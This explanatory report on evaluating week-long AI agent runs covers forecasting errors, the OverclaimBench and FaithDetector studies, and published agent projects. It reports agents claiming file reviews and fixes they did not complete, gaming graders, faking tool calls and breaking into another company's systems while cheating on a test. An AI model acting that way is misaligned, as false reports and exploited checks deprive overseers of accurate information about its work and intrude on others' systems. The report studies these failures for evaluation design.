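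Models more likely give long estimates because they learned about durations from descriptions of human work. The blog post *coding agents sense of time* calls this "anthropocentric time bias" and describes an agent that plans three to four weeks of work and finishes it in eleven minutes. Recent models seem to make some allowance for this when the question specifies whose time to estimate. In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Claude Fable 5 gave estimates about four times longer for a skilled professional than for itself. Anyone who asks an agent for a schedule should therefore specify whose time they mean.

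Agents were much better at estimating how long a finished run had taken, as long as they could see timestamps. Across 23 tasks, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 when it could see its session and 5.38 after the researchers removed the time cues. Without those cues, Fable and Astra were off by a factor of about 2.6. Summaries could easily drop the cues over weeks of work, so a harness should record each stage's start and end times where the agent can find them.

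By contrast, agents underestimate costs. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight models inspected 500 software issues and predicted how many tokens they would use to fix them. Developers charge for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. All eight models underestimated their token use, and the correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39.

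Agents most underestimated the tokens they read, perhaps because the model rereads the history of the run at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 100-step run produces a history of 100,000 tokens, but the model reads about 5 million in total. A 200-step run produces a history twice as long, but the model reads about four times as much, or 20 million tokens. An agent that forecasts from the amount of new material will therefore guess far too low, and its error will grow with the length of the run.

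Even the best forecast made before a run would be wrong for some individual runs, because runs of the same task vary widely. When Bai and colleagues gave a model the same task four times, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many tokens. It therefore makes sense to update the forecast during the run, which a system other than the agent can do. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate forecaster that estimates how many tokens each part of a run will use and how much history it will add for later steps to re-read. In replays of recorded runs, budgeting with these forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget, and the same share of runs finished.

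Agents also overestimate their chances of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success on tasks they completed 22% of the time. Estimates were most accurate when the researchers framed the assessment as a search for bugs.

Agents overestimate the time they need and their success, but underestimate the tokens they will use, so no single correction for optimism will fix all three forecasts. Records of similar runs are a better starting point, as records of similar projects are for railways.

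### Warnings that a budget will run out

A poor forecast does less damage if the agent warns its user once it becomes clear that the budget won't cover the task. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether five models could do this in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, a search task, software issues and a simulated warehouse. They recorded each run without a budget, then replayed it one turn at a time. At each turn, they asked the same model to estimate a range for the remaining cost or declare the task impossible. Because they asked afterwards, the cost of answering didn't count towards the cost of the task.

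In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and mostly revised that assessment in the last fifth.

Although these warnings came late, the harness could have saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, by stopping each run the first time the model called the task impossible. This would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of those runs would have recovered. Suppose 100 runs cost $10 each and 40 of them fail. Stopping early would save between $112 and $256 but lose about two to four successful results. If each result is worth $200, the lost results would be worth more than the savings.

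The tasks were small, with a limit of 2,500 tokens for the puzzle and 12 decisions in the warehouse. The researchers also asked the model the question at every turn, so the results don't show whether an agent would warn of a problem without being asked, which matters in a long run because nobody may be there to ask.

### File reviews with planted defects

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested what agents disclose about work they haven't done. They define overclaiming as asserting, in the final response, an action or a degree of completion that the agent's own record contradicts. Applying this definition doesn't require guessing the agent's intent or judging the quality of its work.

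The OverclaimBench benchmark has five tasks: auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing a set of infrastructure files, deciding whether payment software is ready for release, checking a collection of mathematical proofs, and turning a software team's backlog into a plan. Each task involves 100 to 519 files and ends with the agent writing a short brief. The instructions also ask the agent to describe how it scoped its review.

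The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files. One defect was a fraud alarm whose response someone had switched off, and another was a backup job that reported success although it had been failing for weeks. Before the main test, they checked that a model given only the relevant files reported each defect, and that it reported nothing after they fixed the defect.

Eight commercial models ran in their companies' own harnesses and four open models ran in Claude Code, each with 20 runs per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. Context limits can't explain the commercial models' incomplete reading, since every set of files fit within their context windows. The security audit files took up 3.5% of the smallest model's context window.

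| Outcome | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, but claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

In 774 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. Smyth and colleagues call the agent's report misleading in 622 of these incomplete runs (80.4%), or 55% of all runs. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

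In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. Other reports misled by omission. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payment software, but did not say that it had opened only 136 of them. Like the state IT managers' training plan, that statement would pass a line-by-line check for falsehoods. In one run, Claude Opus 5 candidly reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and named a group of 113 unread ones as the main gap.

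### Where the count is lenient

A file counts as "touched" if the agent or one of its subagents saw at least one line that appears in no other file. Seeing the first ten lines of a 500-line file is usually enough. This rule is lenient, and in 17.8% of the 366 "complete" reviews, the agent had read less than half of the lines. In one of the 366, GPT-5.6 Sol said that it had read all 240 proofs, and this counted as true although it had seen 57% of the text.

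The rule can also be too harsh. If an agent searches every file for passwords, any file without a match counts as untouched because none of its lines appear in the results. Searching can be a sensible way to work through a large repository, even if the review is incomplete. But the agent should then report that it searched the files, since a claim to have read them all in full would still be false.

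A program measured which files an agent had touched, but sorting the incomplete reviews into admissions, omissions and false claims took judgment. Smyth and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, classify them using the agent's report and the lists of touched and untouched files. They ran the classification eight times for each of the 774 incomplete runs, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most disagreements were over whether an agent had claimed a full review or merely failed to mention the gap, which doesn't affect the 80.4% figure. This agreement shows that the judge is consistent, but its verdicts could still be consistently wrong.

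The rates shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce overclaiming. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have affected the comparison between companies.

### False claims and missed defects

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that touched every file. (The paper's discussion describes this as the chance of missing at least one defect, but the published counts are of individual defects.)

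Incomplete reading, not the false claim, is the obvious cause of the extra misses. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8% of the others. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more defects (76.8%), partly because many of those runs were proof reviews, where the defects were hardest to find.

An agent that admits it left files unread gives the user a reason to look further. Of the 1,702 missed defects, 993 (58%) were in reviews where the agent concealed or failed to mention unread files. Another 20% were in reviews where the agent had touched every file, so an accurate account of coverage would not have warned the user.

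In a further 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents. Requiring subagents raised the share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. But among incomplete reviews, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

The paper's conclusion that delegation doesn't improve honesty is right about the incomplete reviews but too pessimistic overall. With delegation, far fewer reviews were incomplete, so misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%. The remaining gaps were also smaller on average, and an agent is perhaps less likely to notice three unread files than a hundred, particularly if a subagent was supposed to read them.

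### Reports from real coding sessions

In everyday use, agents make claims about more than which files they read. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines reports in SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. It counts a claim as unfaithful if the records contradict it or don't fully support it. Of 435 sampled reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

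To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, the researchers used a different sample, made up of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They sorted these into four categories with eleven subtypes, and a few belong to more than one category.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent announced "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
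| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent reported 14 items on a to-do list that had ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent presented a guess about why an audio player was silent as an established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent said a fix was part of a set of changes that had been merged an hour before the fix existed |

Overstated success has three subtypes. In 110 claims, the agent called something complete when a required part was missing. In 71, the work didn't handle a situation that the agent had said it would handle. In the other 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. For example, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the next attempt.

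The test in that example was real, and so was much of the work in the other cases. Similarly, at Crossrail, finished construction was little evidence of whether the railway worked. A reviewer who only confirms that an agent ran its tests will miss most errors of this kind.

Correcting a false claim took a median of three further messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent activity, but a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These figures cover only claims that a user noticed.

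The disputed claims came from an earlier study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used developers' complaints to identify problems across 20,574 sessions. The overall rate of problems fell over time, and inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of them, but it didn't necessarily become more common. For example, if problems fell from 100 to 50 per thousand sessions while misreporting's share rose from 20% to 30%, misreporting would have fallen from 20 to 15 cases per thousand.

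### Detecting false claims automatically

Yang and colleagues used their categories to build FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to extract the checkable claims from a report, compare each with the log and flag the unfaithful ones. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

They compared the two on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, using macro-F1. An F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of real cases found:

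F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. FaithDetector scored 93.06% and the baseline 80.42%.

The practical difference is larger than it appears from those scores. For every 100 unfaithful claims, FaithDetector would find about 87 and raise about nine false alarms, compared with about 60 found and 16 false alarms for the baseline. Judging by the published figures, about one claim in five was unfaithful.

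False alarms would still be a nuisance. FaithDetector wrongly flagged 2.24% of faithful claims. The average report contained about six claims, so if the errors are independent, about one in eight entirely faithful reports of that length would trigger a false alarm. One false alarm concerned an agent's claim that a standard installation command had created a file. The command creates that file automatically, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked.

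Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the human annotations may share errors with the detector, so its true accuracy could be lower. Because the baseline was given only a one-line request, it is also hard to tell whether the four categories helped or whether any detailed instructions would have done as well. A detector that finds most false claims would still be useful for choosing which parts of a long report a person should check. Using it as a reward in training would be riskier, since agents might learn to write false claims that it misses.

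### What the two designs can show

Agents explicitly claimed a full review that they hadn't done in 35.9% of OverclaimBench runs, and 37.24% of the real reports contained an unfaithful claim. These figures are similar but measure different things. The first covers only false claims about reading files, in tasks designed to provoke them. The second covers unfaithful claims of every kind, including sincere mistakes about whether a fix worked, in whatever tasks developers set.

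OverclaimBench is better for comparing models, because they all get the same files and a program checks what they read. The planted defects also show what the user stands to lose. But the benchmark can't measure how often agents overclaim in ordinary work, or detect a false claim that a bug is fixed.

The real sessions are more varied than OverclaimBench's, but they come from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and abandoned work may be missing. The researchers also couldn't restore the original software to test claims, so some claims remained unresolved and the 37.24% figure could be too low even for the sampled reports. An evaluation of long runs could combine the two designs by planting a few defects in otherwise realistic projects and checking every important claim in the final report.

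### Why agents overclaim

Smyth and colleagues develop training furthest as an explanation, and they suggest two ways it could lead to false claims. In specification gaming, the agent learns that false claims are rewarded, as in the earlier example of a grader that catches too few of them. In goal misgeneralisation, the training tasks are easy enough that agents always do what they report, so no false claim is ever rewarded. But nothing in training distinguishes finishing a task from claiming to have finished it, and the difference appears only when the work becomes long or tedious.

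Some evidence supports the first account. OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Yet 93.6% of the later GPT-5.6 models' incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench were misleading. The remedy may still have helped, because the OverclaimBench tasks were all possible and the older models didn't take the same test. It may have taught agents to admit when they can't do a task, but not when they have left a possible one unfinished.

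Agents could also overclaim because they summarise carelessly. An agent that planned to read 240 proofs may report the plan instead of what it did. In the proof reviews, some models that approved a faulty proof restated the faulty step in its correct form, apparently describing the argument they expected rather than the one in the file. Miscounting is less convincing as a general explanation, because an agent is unlikely to mistake a small fraction of the files for all of them. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material still claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

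The direction of the errors partly tests whether agents misreport their work because they lose track of it, since an agent that had merely lost track should sometimes report less than it did. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. Another 21 reports admitted partial completion or failure, and none of them conflicted with the records. This sample is small. Even if one such admission in ten were false, there would be an 11% chance of finding no false ones among 21. OverclaimBench can't add to this evidence because it classed any run that touched every file as "complete" without having the judge read the report, so it would miss an agent that had read everything and said it hadn't.

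An agent that reports its plan instead of its actions will nearly always claim more than it did. One-sided errors therefore wouldn't prove that training caused them, just as one-sided cost overruns don't prove that planners lied.

None of these studies can establish intent, and their definitions deliberately leave it out. There is stronger evidence of intent from an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. As Smyth and colleagues recount, METR's investigators found clear signs of faked tool calls, which careless summarising can't explain, in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from agents that expected a grader to read them. An agent that skips some files and says otherwise isn't necessarily doing the same thing, but evaluators should keep their logs where agents can't alter them.

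A more direct test would stop an incomplete run just before the final report and restart it several times from that point. In some copies, evaluators could ask the agent which files it hadn't opened. If it couldn't answer correctly, it had lost track. If it could, but still claimed a full review in the other copies, ignorance wouldn't explain the claim. Evaluators could also tell some copies that a person would check the report against the log, to see whether the chance of being caught changes what the agent reports. To isolate the effect of training, a developer would have to train two versions of a model on the same tasks, with a grader that checks reports against the log for only one.

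## Published accounts of agents working for days or weeks

Some of the longest recorded agent runs are demonstrations that AI companies staged and wrote up themselves. Three from 2026 are especially useful because the companies published the results for outsiders to check. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had agents build a web browser. Anthropic had its agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. OpenAI's agents solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

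| | Browser (January) | Compiler (February) | Proof (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | About a week | Two weeks | 88 hours, plus 17 to make it checkable by computer |
| Agents at once | Up to about 2,000 | 16 | About 10,000 |
| Cost | Perhaps several million dollars | Just under $20,000 | Several million dollars |
| Main checks | Compiler errors and screenshots | Test suites and real programs | A proof checker |

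These are the makers' own figures, except for the browser's cost, which is an outside estimate.

### A browser that didn't always build

Cursor wanted to see how far agents could get with building a browser, a project that would take a human team months. On 14 January, Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* announced that hundreds of agents had written over a million lines of code in close to a week. The post linked to the code but gave no test results. Two days later, the pseudonymous developer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that an attempt to build the browser produced 34 errors and that none of the last 100 commits (saved sets of changes) compiled cleanly.

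Cursor then added build instructions. On 19 January the blogger Simon Willison followed them and got a working browser. Google's home page and Willison's blog were legible in it, with glitches such as badly styled buttons and a quotation mark that appeared several times (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*).

The broken commits were partly deliberate. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that requiring every commit to be correct had nearly halted the system, because many agents would rush to fix the same small error. Cursor therefore let agents commit code that didn't compile and relied on other agents to repair it soon after. Lin says the error rate stayed small and constant, but published no data on it.

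Software can have a constant error rate and still almost never build. If five errors are awaiting repair on average, and they arise independently, fewer than one commit in 100 will be free of them. Lin and embedding-shapes could therefore both be right. Lin accepts that such a system needs a final round of repairs before a release, but Cursor announced the browser without pointing to a version that worked.

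The week without human help was one run in a project that a person redirected repeatedly. Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that nobody could steer a run once it had started. Between runs, Lin redesigned the harness several times, partly because agents kept announcing success long before they had finished. The instructions also changed, because agents told to implement web standards had spent their time on obscure features. Agents also neglected speed until Lin asked for it explicitly and enforced time limits.

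The agents had instructions to build the browser from scratch, but they used outside libraries, including one that handles much of the page layout. Whether that was goal drift depends on what "from scratch" rules out, which Lin hadn't specified. A later run had a list of banned libraries. One agent also switched off JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because other agents were still building support for it. This was sensible while the work was under way, but anyone receiving the browser would need to know about it.

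Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had mostly kept going for days without drifting from the task. Lin was more cautious in their first post, writing that the system still needed periodic fresh starts to combat drift.

Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated FastRender's code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees. It estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. The firm sells such audits, so it has some interest in finding problems, but it rated the code with the same model it uses for other software.

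It also estimated that people would need about 110 years of combined work to write that much code. That estimate reflects the volume of code, which is a poor guide to progress. Soon after criticising Cursor, embedding-shapes used a single agent to build a basic browser in three days. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that this browser took 20,000 lines and used no outside Rust libraries. It probably does less than Cursor's, but certainly not 50 times less.

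### A compiler that passed 99% of its tests

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a smaller team with a clearer target. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. They worked in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks. Even if all 16 ran the whole time, the average session lasted less than three hours. Each session began without any memory of earlier ones, so the agents had to work out the state of the project from notes and code.

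Carlini spent most of the effort on tests and other feedback rather than on directing the agents hour by hour. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes. The agents then got stuck on the kernel, because all 16 would hit the same bug, fix it and overwrite each other's work.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files that Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, an agent could move some of those files back to GCC and try again. With about 2,800 files and one faulty one, an agent could find it in 12 tests by halving the set of possible files each time. This human decision, probably the most important in the project, turned one enormous pass-or-fail task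 into many small ones that agents could work on separately.

The finished compiler passed 99% of most test suites and built a version of Linux that could boot on three processor families. Carlini reports that the compiler relied on GCC for part of the startup code on x86 processors, that its own assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still buggy, and that the programs it produced ran slowly. He tried hard to fix several of these problems, but the fixes often broke something else.

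Outsiders soon found more problems. The "hello world" example in the project's own instructions failed on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux because the compiler couldn't find some standard files. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports that CCC compiled all 2,844 C files in the kernel without an error, but linking them produced 40,784 errors and no working kernel. Carlini had used GCC's assembler and linker for the demonstration, so the linking failure may be the weakness Carlini had already disclosed.

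The same tester used the compiler to build SQLite, a widely used database program. The resulting build returned correct results for every query but took two hours and six minutes on a benchmark that the GCC build finished in 10.3 seconds. It was 737 times slower overall, but a single query accounted for about 98% of the time, and it was roughly ten times slower on the rest.

That one query probably reveals a hidden fault that made Claude's version take a much longer route to the same answer, perhaps because the compiler had translated something wrongly. A test that checked only the answers would have passed it. harshanu.space attributes the slowdown to small delays that compounded over a billion repetitions of a loop. But such delays don't compound, because if every repetition takes ten times as long, so does the whole loop. The GCC version also finished the query in 0.047 seconds, far too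 quickly for a billion repetitions.

Random testing exposed compiler bugs that made programs give wrong answers. Regehr (2026), whose research group built two tools that generate test programs, cites an outside test in which the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from the other without reporting an error. Regehr then had OpenAI's Codex fix each bug that further testing revealed. After 11 fixes, neither tool found another mistranslation in about 200,000 programs.

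These results help settle a question raised by Lattner (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*. Lattner, who built the Clang compiler, thought that several design choices were made to pass tests and that the compiler wouldn't work well on other code. The errors on new programs support that view, but a compiler built only to pass its tests would have needed far more than 11 repairs. Regehr still expects bugs in parts of C that the two tools don't cover. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) describes one such gap, where the compiler accepts many invalid programs it should reject, although free tests for this exist.

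### The claim that neither worked

In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Gorman (2026) writes that Cursor and Anthropic built a browser and a compiler "that didn't work". This is wrong about the compiler. It met Carlini's main goal, apart from some x86 startup code, and outsiders used it to build a large program that gave correct answers. It would fail as a replacement for GCC, as Carlini said at the time. The browser didn't build when embedding-shapes tried it, but it built three days later. Cursor had never said what the browser had to do to count as finished, so people could keep arguing about whether it worked.

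Gorman has a better argument about "silent failing", in which an agent makes a mistake, doesn't notice and bases later work on it. The mistranslated programs fit this description because the compiler gave no warning, but the browser's 34 errors don't, since any attempt to build it revealed them.

Gorman also says that nobody has shown long autonomous runs to be reliable. Neither of these projects could show that, because reliability is how often a system succeeds over many attempts. The MirrorCode benchmark, in which agents rebuilt many different programs against exact tests, is more relevant.

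### A proof that a computer can check

Mathematicians had long wondered whether the Navier–Stokes equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that they do when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. An unreleased model found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents.

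The agents did the mathematics, but people made several of the strategic decisions, which the 88-hour figure doesn't show. OpenAI's staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about fluids without friction in about 50 hours. This convinced the staff that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from other problems and showed them the solution to the related one. They also passed the best ideas from each group to others, and switched to a newer version of the model partway through.

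The approach also owed a lot to two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told the magazine that the computing had cost several million dollars. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion they wrote for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

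GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours rewriting the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check whether each step follows from the ones before. The agents had exchanged 2.7 million messages, many of which probably contained mistakes, but Lean rejects a proof with even one invalid step. Scientific American says this check "all but guarantees" the result.

People still have to check that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended. For example, the prize problem requires a smooth outside force, and earlier work had found infinite speeds in the frictionless equations under a rough one. If the Lean version had defined "smooth" too loosely, the computer would have accepted a valid proof of the wrong theorem. But checking a statement and its definitions takes far less work than checking a whole proof.

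Lean also doesn't check whether people can follow a proof. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who was working on related problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, called the first AI-written proof in their project "the most horrendous I have ever read", although Lean had verified their result too.

The amount of undiscovered rework left at the end of a run therefore depends heavily on the available checks. A proof in Lean leaves almost no undiscovered rework. The compiler's tests covered only a sample of possible programs, and random testing found errors in others. The browser's checks could show that code compiled or that a page looked right, but not that people would find the browser useful or that engineers could maintain it.

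### A shop with nothing to test against

There is even less to check an agent's work against when it runs a business. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost about a fifth of its starting money, according to Anthropic's account, *Project Vend*.

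The agent ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. After customers became interested in tungsten cubes, it sold the cubes for less than it had paid. It gave discounts to staff because they asked, announced that it would stop, and started again within days. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

A test could have caught the false account number, but the other mistakes are harder to test for. A discount code that works correctly can still be a bad idea, depending on the shop's costs and what the customer would otherwise have paid. The shop's balance revealed the problem only after the shop had lost money.

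This model is now old, and the customers weren't typical, since many were AI researchers who enjoyed testing what they could persuade it to do. Nobody ran the same shop with a human manager, so the experiment can't show how much better a person would have done. In a later phase, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money. They were still easy to persuade, and considered a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, which US law prohibits.

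### What the accounts leave out

Public inquiries examine projects that went wrong, whereas companies mostly publicise agent runs that went well. If a company tried 20 ambitious projects, each with a 10% chance of success, it would have an 88% chance of at least one success. If it published an account of only that success, readers couldn't tell from the account whether the system succeeds 10% of the time or nearly always.

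These accounts disclose some failures. Carlini reports that earlier Claude models couldn't compile large projects, and Lin describes several harnesses that didn't work. OpenAI says it tried all the open Millennium Prize problems, and it announced a solution to only one. But none of the companies repeated its main run under the same conditions, so nobody knows how much of each success was luck.

Basic figures also vary between accounts. Lin's first post mentions hundreds of agents, but the interview gives a peak of about 2,000. Lin also reports a peak of about 1,000 commits an hour. The repository contained nearly 30,000 commits in total, an average of at most about 180 an hour over a week. The figures are compatible, but a reader who saw only the peak would overestimate the work done.

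Human help is harder to trace than the agents' work. Anthropic released the compiler's code and full history but not the prompts, as Shape of Code points out. Carlini's agents had no internet access, but Lattner thinks they drew heavily on existing compilers in the model's training data. An agent that relies on other people's solutions may do much worse on a problem nobody has solved.

Training data is also part of a dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI started its effort after hearing rumours about Buckmaster and Alpöge's project, for which they had used OpenAI's tools. OpenAI denies having seen their work, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying that OpenAI never answered when asked whether it had trained the model on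 their sessions. Outsiders can't determine whether the sessions were used for training.

Outsiders also can't check work that companies keep private. Cursor's first post describes agents converting its own product from one web framework to another over more than three weeks, adding about 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The new code passed Cursor's automatic checks but still needed careful review. Lin later told Willison that the longest run had lasted about a week, so those three weeks may not have been continuous. This project is closer to ordinary commercial work than writing a browser from scratch is, but nobody outside Cursor can try to build the code and count the errors.

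## Designing an evaluation for weeks of agent work

Six failures from the project record are worth testing for in agents, though the case is stronger for some than for others. The table's last column gives a judgment on whether each failure's cause could operate in an agent.

| Failure | In projects | In agents | Does the mechanism carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrun | 51% of 11,011 projects went over budget, a few of them enormously | Eight models all underestimated the tokens they would use | Partly. Spreading faults and poor forecasts do, but competing for funds doesn't |
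| Undiscovered errors | By Cooper's estimate, errors stay hidden for a quarter to three quarters of the planned design time | Random tests exposed silent faults in a compiler that had passed 99% of most test suites | Yes |
| Late integration | Crossrail was "95% complete" almost four years before its central section opened | No agent finished any of 32 connected projects, though the best completed 38.5% of the subtasks | Yes |
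| Goal drift | The FBI kept changing what it wanted from Virtual Case File | Menon and colleagues saw models hold a goal for 30 steps, but some continued another agent's drift | Weakly |
| Optimistic reports | Going by managers' own accounts, about 40% of status reports on high-risk IT projects are too rosy | Smyth and colleagues found that 55% of file reviews were incomplete and misleading | The result does, but the motive differs |
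| Dependence on one test | Hubble's makers trusted one device over two that contradicted it | Yang and colleagues describe a plugin that passed a test with a stand-in program and then hung | Yes |

The engineering projects provide the weakest evidence for goal drift, because the FBI's changes were authorised. The reason to test agents for drift comes from experiments on agents.

Depending on one test may be worse with agents than it was with Hubble's polishers, who were only mistaken, because agents sometimes game the test. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents tried to exploit the environment or the grading program in 13.8% of runs.

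### Where the comparison breaks down

Evaluators can repeat an agent's run and log all of it. Nobody can do that with a railway project, so researchers who study such projects have had to infer causes that evaluators can test. But the logs are hard to check. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that the log of a long run can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, and that even an automated search can miss things. They published their own logs so that outsiders could look too.

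Copies of one model also tend to overlook the same mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written each one. They accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models', even after the researchers allowed for how lenient each judge was.

This limits what extra reviewers can add. Suppose three reviewers each miss 30% of faults. If they miss faults independently, only 2.7% get past all three. But suppose they are copies of a model that never notices a certain 20% of faults and misses one in eight of the rest. Each still misses 30%, but together they miss about 20%.

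Using a different model for the second review helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model caught 42.7% of known errors, while one review from that model and one from another caught 56.7%. The size of the gain is uncertain because a single model had produced all the material and the researchers couldn't check the older same-model results against the raw output. Different models may also share blind spots. The 14 agent configurations in *PROBE* (2026) found similar kinds of bugs, but these differed from the kinds that human maintainers fixed. Agents reported more local faults, such as wrong arithmetic, while maintainers fixed more cases where the software didn't handle all its possible inputs. Some of the checking should therefore not rely on a language model.

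An agent's incentives also come from training, which changes with every new model, while a manager's come from an employer and a career. Flyvbjerg found no improvement in transport cost estimates over 70 years, so the errors made on old railways are still a fair guide to those on new ones, but a result about an agent can be out of date within months. If developers train on the evaluation, a better score may only show that the agent has learned the test.

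The project record is therefore useful as a list of what can go wrong, but its percentages are not forecasts for agents.

### Fixing the target before the run

Evaluators should start with a numbered list of requirements, each with a way to check whether the work meets it. They also need a baseline for time and money, written limits on what the agent may do, and the name of whoever may change any of these. Kapoor and colleagues think opinions of Cursor's browser and Anthropic's compiler differed so sharply partly because neither team had specified what it was measuring. A browser can be good evidence that agents work productively for a week without being good evidence that they make software people would want to use.

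The rules should also cover human help. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent publish a simple iPhone app, and people had to intervene five times. Four of the interventions resulted from Apple's requirements or problems with the setup, and one was needed because the agent couldn't find login details it already had. A count of five alone would have made the agent look much less independent than it was. The researchers also held two rehearsals, which exposed faults in the harness. Rehearsals are worthwhile because a missing permission could otherwise ruin a three-week run.

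Next, the agent forecasts its working time, token use and chance of meeting the requirements. The timer has to be out of the agent's reach, as it was in the tests by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko.

The agent's first plan is also worth keeping. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) sorts the contents of an agent's plan, log and report into the same six types of action, so evaluators can compare what the agent intended, did and claimed. With categories this broad, they could detect that an agent skipped a planned activity, but probably not that it did the activity badly.

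### Checks the agent did not build

Evaluators copy the agent's files at fixed intervals and run their own checks on the copy. The agent should not write or see these checks.

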